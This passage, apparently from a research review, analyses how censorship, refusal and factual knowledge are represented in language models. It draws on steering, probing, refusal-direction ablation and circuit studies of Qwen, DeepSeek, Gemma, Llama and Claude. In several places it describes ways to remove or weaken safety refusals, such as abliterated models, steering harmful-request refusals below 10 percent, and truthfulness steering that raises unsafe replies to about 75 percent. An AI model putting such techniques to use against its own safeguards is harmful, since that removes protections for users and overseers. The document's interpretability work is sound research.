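Two rows of the table involve directions in activation space. For honesty steering, Casademunt and colleagues took the model's mean activations under instructions to be accurate, subtracted its mean activations under instructions to be inaccurate, and added the resulting direction as the model wrote its answer. They kept the strength low because higher settings degraded the text. In Qwen3-32B, the steering reduced the share of contradicted facts from 22 to 10 percent.

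For the other row, they used published versions of both models from which a third party had removed the refusal direction. Both versions stated more facts and contradicted fewer than the originals. If the refusal direction had encoded many of these facts, we would expect the models to state fewer after its removal. But the third party had also lightly fine-tuned the models to repair any damage, and even unrelated fine-tuning can weaken censorship. The result therefore shows that a model can state the facts without its refusal direction, but not how much of the improvement came from removing it.

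The smaller model still contradicted 38 percent of the facts after this change, so much of its censorship did not depend on the refusal direction. This makes sense because a model that recites the government's position isn't refusing to answer.

### Guesses, gaps and famous facts

A model could state some of these facts without having stored them. Someone who knew only that the Chinese government punishes dissidents could guess that Liu Xiaobo's family faced surveillance after he won the Nobel Peace Prize. In sample answers to a question about this, Qwen3-32B sometimes correctly named his wife as Liu Xia, but other times called her Wang Jie, Zhang Lili or Zhao Weigui. One answer called her Liu Xiaoyu and gave the couple a son, yet the judge counted nine facts as stated and none as contradicted. The judge checked only the listed facts, so invented details could pass, though it gave this answer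 an overall honesty score of only 20 out of 100.

The model is less likely to have guessed details such as the influence of Charter 77. A useful control would be to ask about invented events, such as a crackdown that never happened. If honesty fine-tuning also made the model describe those events, part of the gain would come from a greater willingness to criticise the government. Casademunt and colleagues did not report such a test.

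The opposite error is also possible, because the models may never have learned some of the facts they didn't state. Choosing the questions with the least accurate answers selects both questions that the model is trained to answer falsely and questions whose answers it doesn't know. No method eliminated false answers, and the results don't show whether the remaining ones come from censorship or ignorance. GPT-4.1 mini's score of 97.8 percent doesn't help distinguish the two, because the list of facts came from its own answers.

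A more informative test would compare each model with an otherwise identical copy that had no censorship training. If such a copy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking stated 74 percent of the facts, censorship training would have erased almost none of them. If it stated 95 percent, about 20 percentage points might be lost or still hidden. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that many facts survived but not that all of them did.

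The test also favours facts that are likely to survive censorship. Casademunt and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for well-known aspects of each subject and discarded any fact that GPT-4.1 mini mentioned only once or twice. A model has probably seen the remaining facts many times in training. Censorship might do more damage to facts that appeared in only a few documents.

### Whether models recognise their own false answers

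A model that gives a false answer might still recognize that the answer is false. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen model its own answers, presented as another system's, and asked whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on truthful answers and accuracy on untruthful ones, so guessing scores 50 percent. Qwen3-32B scored 86 percent and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 83 percent. GPT-4.1 mini, judging the same answers, scored 92 percent on Qwen3-32B's and 96 percent on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's.

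When each model was instead asked directly whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, the scores fell to 75 and 34 percent. The smaller model reported errors after 52 percent of its truthful answers but only 21 percent of its untruthful ones. It could evidently detect most of its false answers, but whether it reported them depended on how it was asked.

But a model can sometimes detect a false answer without knowing the relevant fact. An answer that praises the government's constant protection of religious freedom is recognisable as propaganda from its phrasing alone, and the models were asked about bias and evasion as well as accuracy. The online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 often went on to write further examples of censored questions, with both official and unbiased replies.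 These examples show that the models had learned what censored answers look like.

Casademunt and colleagues also trained probes on 306 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same statement, such as "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale", but one put it after an instruction to be accurate and the other after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes reached a balanced accuracy of 71 percent on Qwen3-32B's answers about censored subjects and 83 percent on the smaller model's. They take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true.

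The probes are weak evidence for that conclusion. Because both halves of a pair contain the same statement, a probe can only learn the effect of the instruction, which may be closer to an intention to deceive than to falsehood. The same probes had AUROCs of only 0.61 and 0.53 on TruthfulQA, but 0.79 and 0.82 on a set of role-played lies. They may therefore detect that a model is being deceptive or evasive, and a model could be either without having stored the correct answer.

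### Comparing the probabilities of true and false statements

Another way to look for suppressed facts is to measure how probable a model finds a true statement, whether or not it would write it. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, did this for 31 facts on subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Taiwan. Each true statement had false alternatives modelled on official accounts. The margin for a fact is

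margin = log P(true statement) − log P(most probable false alternative)

where the log-probability of a statement is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A positive margin means that the model gives the true statement more probability than any of the alternatives.

For the prompt "Tiananmen Square events", the true statement was that the government deployed military forces against civilian protesters in 1989, and one alternative described a patriotic celebration that ended peacefully. The margin in Qwen3-8B-Base was +17.96, so the true statement was about 60 million times as probable as the most probable alternative. For "Tiananmen Square legacy", the true statement was that mainland China censors discussion of the massacre, and one alternative was that Chinese schools discuss it openly. The margin was −17.56, so a false statement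 was about 40 million times as probable as the true one.

Fourteen of the 31 margins were positive. These included eight of the nine for facts that Sanchez classed as neutral, but only one of the five for facts classed as provocative. Sanchez concludes that the model has the knowledge and suppresses it as the framing becomes more provocative. But the categories contain different facts, as the two Tiananmen examples show, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of framing from a difference in knowledge.

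Qwen3-8B-Base has not had chat training, which is probably when a developer would add most of the censorship, so its negative margins may reflect the text it learned from. The margin also depends on wording, because a sentence in unusual words gets a lower probability even if the model has the fact. The large positive margin does suggest that the base model learned the central fact about the massacre, but a negative margin is not good evidence of suppression.

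Sanchez then added a small network, called an adapter, after the last layer and trained it to prefer the true statements for 15 of the facts. It learned all 15, as expected, because the training supplied the correct choices. On the other 16 facts, the 8-billion-parameter model had positive margins for 11 percent with one version of the adapter and 22.5 percent with another. Sanchez compares this with 6.5 percent without an adapter, but the paper's main results show positive margins for 14 of 31 facts, or 45 percent, in the unmodified model. Sanchez doesn't reconcile these figures, so it's unclear whether the adapter recovered any facts.

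### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the reasoning contains facts that the answer omits, the model has retrieved them and then withheld them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) tested for this on 646 topics from articles that Chinese censors had removed from the internet. On 72 topics, R1's reasoning contained some of the topic's keywords but its answer contained none. This happened on none of 20 topics unrelated to China.

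The keywords came from the prompt, however, so R1 could repeat them in its reasoning without recalling anything about the topic. The study shows that R1 sometimes starts on one subject and then switches to another, but it does not show that R1 recalls a fact and conceals it. Qiu and colleagues also used DeepSeek's online service, which blocked four of the prompts, so filters outside the model might have altered other answers.

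R1 often skips its reasoning on sensitive subjects. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 wrote no reasoning for any of them. It gave a stock statement favourable to China in 97 percent of cases and refused in the rest. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13 percent of the same prompts.

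In the same study, Naseh and colleagues also created suppression themselves by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science stayed close to those of a model trained without them. It also censored other Chinese subjects more often. Thirty examples seem too few to erase what a model has learned about Taiwan, but the researchers did not test whether those facts survived, which would have directly tested whether suppression damages knowledge.

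In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested whether skipping the reasoning causes refusals in DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. In a balanced set of 300 responses, the model had skipped its reasoning in 96 percent of the refusals, but only 60 percent of the responses without reasoning were refusals. When they forced it to skip the reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three, which suggests that skipping the reasoning does little to cause refusal in this model.

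Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, looked for directions that control both behaviours. In ordinary chat models, they estimated a direction running from compliance to refusal. They measured activations from a neutral point, the average for prompts where refusal was uncertain. Moving activations to this point made refusal about as likely as not. Moving them further towards compliance brought the probability of refusing harmful requests below 10 percent in most models.

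In models trained on R1's outputs, Cyberey and Evans found another direction that suppresses reasoning, and subtracting it also removed censorship. In Rager and colleagues' test, forcing the model to skip its reasoning rarely led to refusal, so this direction probably does more than suppress reasoning. It may also represent a decision to avoid the subject. If the model answers accurately after the direction is subtracted, the facts must have survived both the censorship training and the subtraction.

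A model's written reasoning, which is separate from any facts stored in its weights, can also help sustain a refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering reversed 39 percent of refusals in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B when the model kept its original reasoning, 70 percent when the researchers removed that reasoning, and 94 percent when the model wrote new reasoning under steering.

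### What retained facts imply about storage

The elicitation results rule out the simplest version of a shared representation, in which a model that learns to suppress a fact also loses it. They don't show that the fact and its suppression occupy separate parts of the activation space, because censorship training could leave the stored fact unchanged and change only how later layers respond to it.

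In the earlier three-dimensional example, the reading was 3 along v, the direction for political sensitivity, and 5 along f, the direction for a fact. Suppose censorship training makes a later layer trigger a stock answer whenever the reading along v exceeds 2. The model then gives the stock answer, although the reading along f is still 5. A different prompt format might keep that layer from triggering the stock answer, and the model would state the fact. However, the two directions overlap, so ablating v would still weaken the reading along f.

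A model could therefore pass every test in the table and still get facts wrong after someone ablates its political-sensitivity direction, as Qwen3-8B did in Frank's experiment. Successful elicitation also doesn't show that censorship left the usual route to a fact intact, because a new prompt might reach the fact through an alternative recall path like those Hochman and colleagues found.

Fact retention is more informative about methods that change a model's behaviour without targeting a particular direction. New prompts and unrelated fine-tuning made these models both less censored and more accurate, so censorship can be lifted without a model losing facts. Researchers could test whether the representations overlap by running the exact ablation missing from Frank's sweep, with matched random controls, and counting how many of the 1,500 facts the model still states.

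## Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for harm

Chat models decline some questions because the request is harmful and others because they lack the information to answer. The replies can look alike, since both often begin with an apology. If one mechanism produces both, removing a model's safety refusals may also stop it from declining questions it can't answer correctly. The model would then make up answers, which would make it look as if the intervention had destroyed knowledge that the model never had.

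Refusing a factual question is not a reliable sign of ignorance. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) let 16 models decline factual questions, then made them answer the ones they had declined. They used the results to estimate the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more likely a model was to get a question wrong, the more likely it was to refuse it. They found that refusals could be unreliable even in models with high accuracy, and that a model's family predicted this correlation better than its size did.

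### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by

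separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

or the reverse for features that mark unknown names. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that worked only for films would rank poorly. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active for LeBron James, and another for an invented player called Wilson Brown.

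Adding the unknown-name direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model said Wilson Brown was a baseball player and gave a precise date of birth. Editing the weights so that the model could not write along the unknown-name direction reduced refusals much more. The steering was strong, with the added vector about twice as long as the activation. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

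These features came from SAEs trained on the base model, which has had no chat training. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training used an existing familiarity signal to teach the model to decline. Familiarity differs from truth, which fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that internal states track recall better than correctness.

The features also affect recall. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction at a known name, the attention heads that extract facts attended less to that name. The facts could therefore still be present in the activation at the name even though the model did not move them to the end of the prompt.

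### A refusal that happens by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced similar features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with a network of more interpretable features, worked backwards from an output word to the features that contributed to it, and tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

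When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replies that it can't find a record of him. In the trace, a group of "can't answer" features promotes this reply. Features that are active in almost any user conversation activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "Basketball". Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport.

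This circuit can also fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Some known-name features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, even though Claude lacked the answer. Strongly suppressing these features led Claude to decline instead.

Lindsey and colleagues analysed harmful requests separately. In one example, Claude refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Across many harmful prompts, features for particular dangers activate more general "harmful request" features, which in turn activate refusal features. This is nearly the opposite of the Batkin circuit, in which the model declines unless it recognises what it is asked about.

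Both circuits promote the same first word, "I", as in "I apologize". Lindsey and colleagues traced them on different prompts, so their results don't establish how many features the two circuits share. Their tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to make the interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the unknown-name features did not make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, whereas the similar test in Gemma did make the model decline when asked about LeBron James.

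### When a harmful purpose changes a factual answer

In preliminary work on the same model, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) tested how a user's harmful intent affects answers the model knows. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the user first stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. This is close to guessing, whereas a model that deliberately chose wrong answers would score near zero.

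Claude still distinguished the right answer internally. A "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93 percent of cases, though it was less active than without the harmful purpose. But the attention heads that normally select the correct option no longer did so reliably. Goel and colleagues traced much of the problem to a feature that is active when Claude refuses a request and suggests an alternative. This feature interacted with features for harmful phrases to reduce these heads' attention, but had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature. Steering against it raised accuracy to 93 percent.

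In this case, a safety feature made the model give wrong answers even though it still had information about which option was right. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name direction also reduced attention to where the model held the relevant information. The two kinds of refusal may therefore interfere with factual answers in similar ways, even though different signals trigger them.

### Comparing the two refusals directly

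Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal on closely matched prompts. Each set contains four questions with similar wording. In one set, the user asks how to find a phone number:

| Type of prompt | Whose number | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Zane Carter, a character in a novel | Decline, because the target is fictional |
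| Control for unknown | The Library of Congress | Answer |
| Harmful | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building | Decline, because the number is private |
| Control for harmful | The building's management office | Answer |

Son and colleagues tested three chat models, each in its original form and in a version trained to decline first unknown and then harmful questions. They kept the 213 sets for which all six models declined both refusal prompts and answered both controls. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt and calculated the average shift from control to unknown and the average shift from control to harmful.

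The cosine between these shifts peaked a quarter to half of the way through the layers. Son and colleagues also trained probes on one kind of refusal to separate refused prompts from controls, then tested them on the other kind. In the table, chance performance is 0.5.

| Model | Peak cosine | Safety probe on safety prompts | Safety probe on knowledge prompts | Knowledge probe on knowledge prompts | Knowledge probe on safety prompts |
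|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.794 | 0.818 | 0.847 | 0.947 | 0.589 |
| Llama 3 8B, retrained | 0.745 | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.960 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.962 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained | 0.750 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.962 | 0.597 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.711 | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.962 | 0.586 |
| Gemma 2 9B, retrained | 0.699 | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.956 | 0.595 |

The cosines are far above chance, and they were similar in two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B (0.78) and Gemma 3 12B (0.72). The probes transferred well from safety to knowledge but poorly in the other direction. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared component first triggers the refusal and later layers then specify the reason. They also think safety refusals rely more on the shared component than knowledge refusals do.

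The retraining experiments provide some behavioural evidence that the two kinds of refusal are connected. Training the original models only on safety raised the share of trivia questions they declined from 17 to 32 percent in Llama, from 25 to 40 in Qwen and from 12 to 42 in Gemma. Training them only to decline questions whose answers they did not know raised their refusals of harmful requests by 10 to 13 percentage points. The second result is harder to interpret because the original models refused only 12 to 57 percent of harmful requests, whereas the chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested refused nearly all harmful instructions.

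### Measurements that follow from the cosine

Son and colleagues also split each shift into a part along a common direction and a part perpendicular to it. They report a common part of 0.92 to 0.95 and a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39, which they take to show that the shared part is dominant. But both numbers follow from the cosine. Let k and s be the knowledge and safety shifts, scaled to length 1, and let c be their cosine. The common direction lies halfway between them, so

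common part = √((1 + c)/2)

remainder = √((1 − c)/2)

These give 0.92 and 0.39 for c = 0.699, and 0.95 and 0.32 for c = 0.794. Even perpendicular shifts would have a common part of 0.71, so 0.92 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks.

The remainders, (k − s)/2 for knowledge and (s − k)/2 for safety, are exact opposites. The "knowledge-specific" and "safety-specific" directions therefore lie on the same axis, and steering towards one steers the model away from the other.

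This affects the evidence that the two kinds of refusal diverge in the last layers. Son and colleagues took the knowledge-specific direction from the final layer and measured both shifts along it at every layer. The readings stayed near zero through most of the network, then became positive for knowledge and negative for safety. The definition of the direction guarantees the opposite signs at the final layer, but not the sudden growth in earlier layers. That growth may partly reflect the size of the activations, because activations usually grow in later layers of a transformer and Son and colleagues did not rescale the shifts before measuring them. They found the same late divergence when they took the direction from other layers, but growing activations could explain that too.

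The late layers seem to contain information about the reason for refusing. Son and colleagues translated the common direction at the final layer into vocabulary words and found that it promoted "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed "sure". The difference between the two shifts separated words such as "presently" and "Based" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

Steering gave similar results. Adding either shift at the layer with the peak cosine generally made the retrained models decline more control prompts, though the effect was large in Llama and small in Gemma. In an example based on one matched pair, adding the knowledge-specific direction made the model attribute its refusal to a lack of information, while adding the safety-specific direction made it mention safety. This suggests that these directions influence the stated reason, but a single example can't show how consistently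 they do so.

### Harm signals in the "unknown" prompts

The high cosine might come from the prompts rather than from a shared refusal mechanism. Zane Carter is fictional, but a request for his phone number still resembles a request for private information, so a model might decline it partly for privacy reasons. Even Gemma's ordinary reply to the question about Wilson Brown's birth date mentions "personal details".

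Many of the other topics raise the same concern, including surveillance, forged documents, fraud, malware and weapons. Only 31 of the 213 sets come from the four categories about expert guidance, eligibility, interpreting rules and recommending decisions. The other 182 concern private data, wrongdoing or physical harm. Within each set, the unknown prompt keeps the topic and as much of the request as possible but refers to something invented. For example, a question about getting into someone's account at a bank that doesn't exist would still be about breaking into an account.

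The controls could make this problem worse. Son and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to remove deception and harmful intent from the control prompts, as well as invented names. If an unknown prompt suggested harm and its control did not, the knowledge shift would include a harm signal and would therefore align with the safety shift. They reduced the problem by rejecting unknown prompts that contained words such as "hack" or "illegally", but a request can suggest harm without those words. They also checked that the models declined the unknown prompts, but not that the models gave lack of knowledge as the reason.

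A harm signal would also explain why the probes transferred unevenly. If both sets of refused prompts suggested harm, the safety probes should separate unknown prompts from their controls about as well as they separate harmful prompts from theirs, and they did. The knowledge probes could use an easier cue, because only the unknown prompts contained invented names. A probe that relied on those names would do poorly on safety prompts, which don't contain them. The uneven transfer therefore doesn't show that safety refusals depend more on a shared component.

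Another difference shared by both pairs in the phone-number example is that the refused prompts ask about a named person and the controls ask about an institution. A general contrast between people and institutions would therefore contribute to both shifts. Son and colleagues showed that shared sentence templates do not explain the similarity, but their test would not detect a shared difference between refused prompts and controls.

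They repeated the analysis of Qwen3.5 9B on 125 sets derived from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound unsafe. The cosine was 0.76 and the transfer was again uneven. Because these prompts also come from a safety test, they could contain the same harm signals. A better test would use questions like Ferrando and colleagues', such as who directed a film that doesn't exist. If the shift for those questions still had a cosine of about 0.7 with the safety shift, the case for a shared refusal component would be much stronger.

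### Starting and stopping other kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. These cosines need a different baseline from those of Son and colleagues, because ten of the 11 directions used the same harmless prompts as a control. If the average activations for unanswerable, harmful and harmless prompts were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), subtracting the harmless average from the other two would give (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5 although the three averages are perpendicular. Cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore weak evidence of a common mechanism.

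Steering provided better evidence. Adding any of the 11 directions generally made the models decline more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and which direction was added mainly affected how they phrased the refusal. But at the strengths for which Joad and colleagues report full results, the models often declined almost everything, which would hide differences between the directions.

Removing a direction was more selective. After Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, the models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the prompts in the non-safety categories. In a test that pooled different kinds of refusal, ablating one version of the safety direction reversed only 2 to 14 percent of refusals, depending on the model. Ablating a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 70 to 87 percent. This suggests that the kinds of refusal share something that the safety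 direction doesn't capture.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions are needed to control refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably produce and suppress it, beyond which adding more helps little. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one direction was enough for safety refusals. But ablating as many as five safety directions at once did little to stop the models refusing when they had a system prompt instruction to decline every request.

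Wang, Miehling and colleagues then estimated directions for this more general kind of refusal, but even five directions did not control it reliably. Ablating them barely reduced refusals in Llama and made Qwen's text less coherent. This may be partly because they compared activations at the end of complete refusals and complete answers, when it was already settled whether the model would refuse. For safety refusals, they compared activations on the prompts, before any reply.

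Their general refusals also come from following an instruction, not from lacking a fact, so the result doesn't test knowledge-based refusal. It does show that a model can refuse without relying on the safety directions. Together with Joad and colleagues' results, it suggests that activating the safety direction is one way to make a model refuse, and that other kinds of refusal can occur without it.

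### Neurons linked to wrong answers and compliance

A shared mechanism might instead control the willingness to answer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used fewer than 0.1 percent of a model's neurons to predict whether its answer to a trivia question would be wrong, with 70 to 84 percent accuracy across six models. Amplifying these neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's mistaken objections and comply with harmful instructions. They suggest that invented answers and harmful compliance both come from a tendency to give users what they ask for.

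Later studies disagree about what these neurons do. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), setting them to zero in three models changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons, but that they were a sample from larger correlated groups. No neuron was selected for all three question sets. The neurons may therefore influence compliance without being where a model stores facts or judgements of harm.

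### A shared refusal is not a shared store

Two signals can lead to the same refusal without sharing a representation. Suppose a model refuses whenever u + h exceeds 1, where u measures how unfamiliar a name is and h how harmful the request is. An unfamiliar name with u = 2 and a harmful request with h = 2 would each raise the sum enough to trigger a refusal. A direction estimated from that sum would look the same in both cases, even if the model computed u and h in different places and stored the facts about each name somewhere else. A shared refusal direction is therefore evidence that the two cases share an output behaviour, not that the model stores facts and harms together.

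The distinction between the two kinds of refusal matters for interpreting errors after an intervention. If ablating the shared direction stops the model from declining questions about unfamiliar names, the model will answer some of them and get many of those answers wrong. Its overall error rate would then rise even if it had lost no factual knowledge. A test for lost knowledge should therefore exclude the questions that the model declined for lack of knowledge before the intervention.

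## How steering truthfulness affects refusal, and how changing refusal affects factual accuracy

If a model represents truthfulness and refusal together, making it more truthful should change how often it refuses, and changing how often it refuses should affect its accuracy. Researchers have tested both, and some of the effects are large. But these effects are evidence of a shared representation only if they are larger than the effects of an equally strong intervention unrelated to truth or refusal.

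### Making a model more truthful

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) first tested two existing methods for making models more truthful. Inference-Time Intervention shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, and TruthX edits activations along a direction learned by a separate network. Both raised Llama 3 8B's score on TruthfulQA but also made the model comply with more harmful requests.

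Mahmoud and colleagues also applied Inference-Time Intervention to three Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, a classifier judged 26, 9 and 21 percent of their replies unsafe, respectively. On StrongReject, a second collection, the shares were 14, 24 and 8 percent. The 13-billion model therefore had the lowest share of unsafe replies on AdvBench but the highest on StrongReject. Mahmoud and colleagues give no figures for the unmodified models, but in Arditi and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, these complied with at most 0.5 percent of harmful requests.

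Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a hallucination direction of their own, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. They corrected the matrix W with which an MLP writes to the residual stream. With a correction of rank 1, the matrix's output for an input x becomes

Wx + α(c·x)b

where training finds the vectors b and c, and α sets the strength. Whatever the input, the correction moves the output along b. The training data consisted of TruthfulQA questions paired with false answers, so b should point towards whatever makes the model produce such answers. A positive α steers the model towards hallucination and a negative one steers it away.

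| Strength α | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At a strength of −2, there was little sign of a trade-off. TruthfulQA accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points, about one standard error for 800 questions, and unsafe replies on AdvBench rose from about 4 to 11 out of roughly 500. The large changes began at −3. From there, accuracy rose steadily by about 3 points per step, while unsafe replies on AdvBench jumped by 41 points between −3 and −4.

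The low starting score makes the gain in accuracy hard to interpret. Llama 3 8B scored only 14.4 percent without steering, but elsewhere in the paper it scored 34.8 percent when it had to pick the one true answer and 52.8 percent under a scoring rule that allows several true answers. Mahmoud and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the model lost points in the steering experiment by declining or hedging, steering could have raised its score just by making it answer more directly, which would also make it comply with more harmful requests.

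One of the paper's examples shows that a model can answer more questions without being more truthful. The ordinary model declines a question about race and crime. The reply labelled "truthful" gives six crime rates and attributes them to the FBI, but all six end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests that the model made them up.

General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the whole table, since it would normally lower TruthfulQA accuracy rather than raise it. Still, some steered replies have garbled openings, such as "I'm't excited to talk about a virus" and "I'm'd be happy to help you", which suggests that the intervention was disruptive.

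Mahmoud and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with random directions of the same strength, so it's unclear how much of the rise in unsafe replies depended on this particular direction. They also tested only one positive strength. If α = 5 made the model comply with harmful requests as often as α = −5, the compliance would have little to do with truthfulness. Another useful control would be a correction trained on true answers to the same questions. If subtracting this correction also removed refusals, the cause would be the style of the training answers rather than their falsehood.

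### Attention heads that affect both

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads that carry information about both hallucination and refusal. To find the heads involved in hallucination, they silenced one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer changed. Let D(y) be the log-probability of answer y in the intact model minus its log-probability with the head silenced. The head's score is

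C = D(wrong answer) − D(right answer)

Suppose silencing a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1. The score is C = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the head contributes more to the wrong answer and counts as a hallucination head. A negative score means the head contributes more to the right answer. Mahmoud and colleagues scored refusal heads in the same way, using a refusal and a harmful reply as the two answers.

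They report a notable overlap between the two groups of heads. When they silenced the top 20 heads in the overlap and strengthened the heads that work against refusal, Llama 3 8B produced far more unsafe replies. These changes therefore affect refusal, but the experiment did not include a comparison with silencing 20 random heads. It also did not measure whether the changes made the model more truthful, as the shared-head explanation predicts.

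The overlap could come from the question format. Both tests gave the model two options and required it to reply with only "A" or "B". Some heads presumably help answer any such question, for instance by copying the chosen option's letter to the end of the prompt. These heads could score highly in both tests without representing either truth or harm.

Some overlap would also occur by chance. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and nearly every head will score at least slightly above or below zero. If half of them favoured wrong answers and half, independently, favoured refusal, about 256 would do both. Mahmoud and colleagues don't compare their overlap with the amount expected by chance.

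They also found that steering towards truthfulness weakened the refusal heads. However, they measured this on 157 harmful requests chosen because the same steering had already made the model comply with them. Some weakening of whatever produces refusal was therefore almost guaranteed.

### Removing refusal and testing accuracy

Researchers have also run the reverse experiment, changing refusal and measuring accuracy. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of their 13 chat models so that the models could no longer write along the refusal direction, then ran six standard tests. The table shows the changes averaged across the models.

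| Test | What it measures | Average change, in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of academic subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
| ARC | School science | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 |
| TinyHellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 0.0 | −2.5 to +3.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 |

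Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions are Qwen 7B, which lost 2 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which lost between 1 and 1.5 points on MMLU and WinoGrande. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell in every model. A general loss of knowledge is an unlikely cause, because MMLU depends much more on stored facts and barely changed.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that this happens because many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B replies that the government does not lie about this and that there is no conclusive evidence for alien ships. The edited version says there is no definitive proof, but then gives reasons why governments might hide the truth, such as national security and fear of panic.

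The edited model still mentions the lack of proof, so it has kept the relevant fact, but it has become less likely to challenge the question. This fits Arditi and colleagues' explanation, although they did not test it by comparing scores on sensitive and ordinary questions. If they are right, the drop should nearly disappear on TruthfulQA questions about subjects such as nutrition or proverbs.

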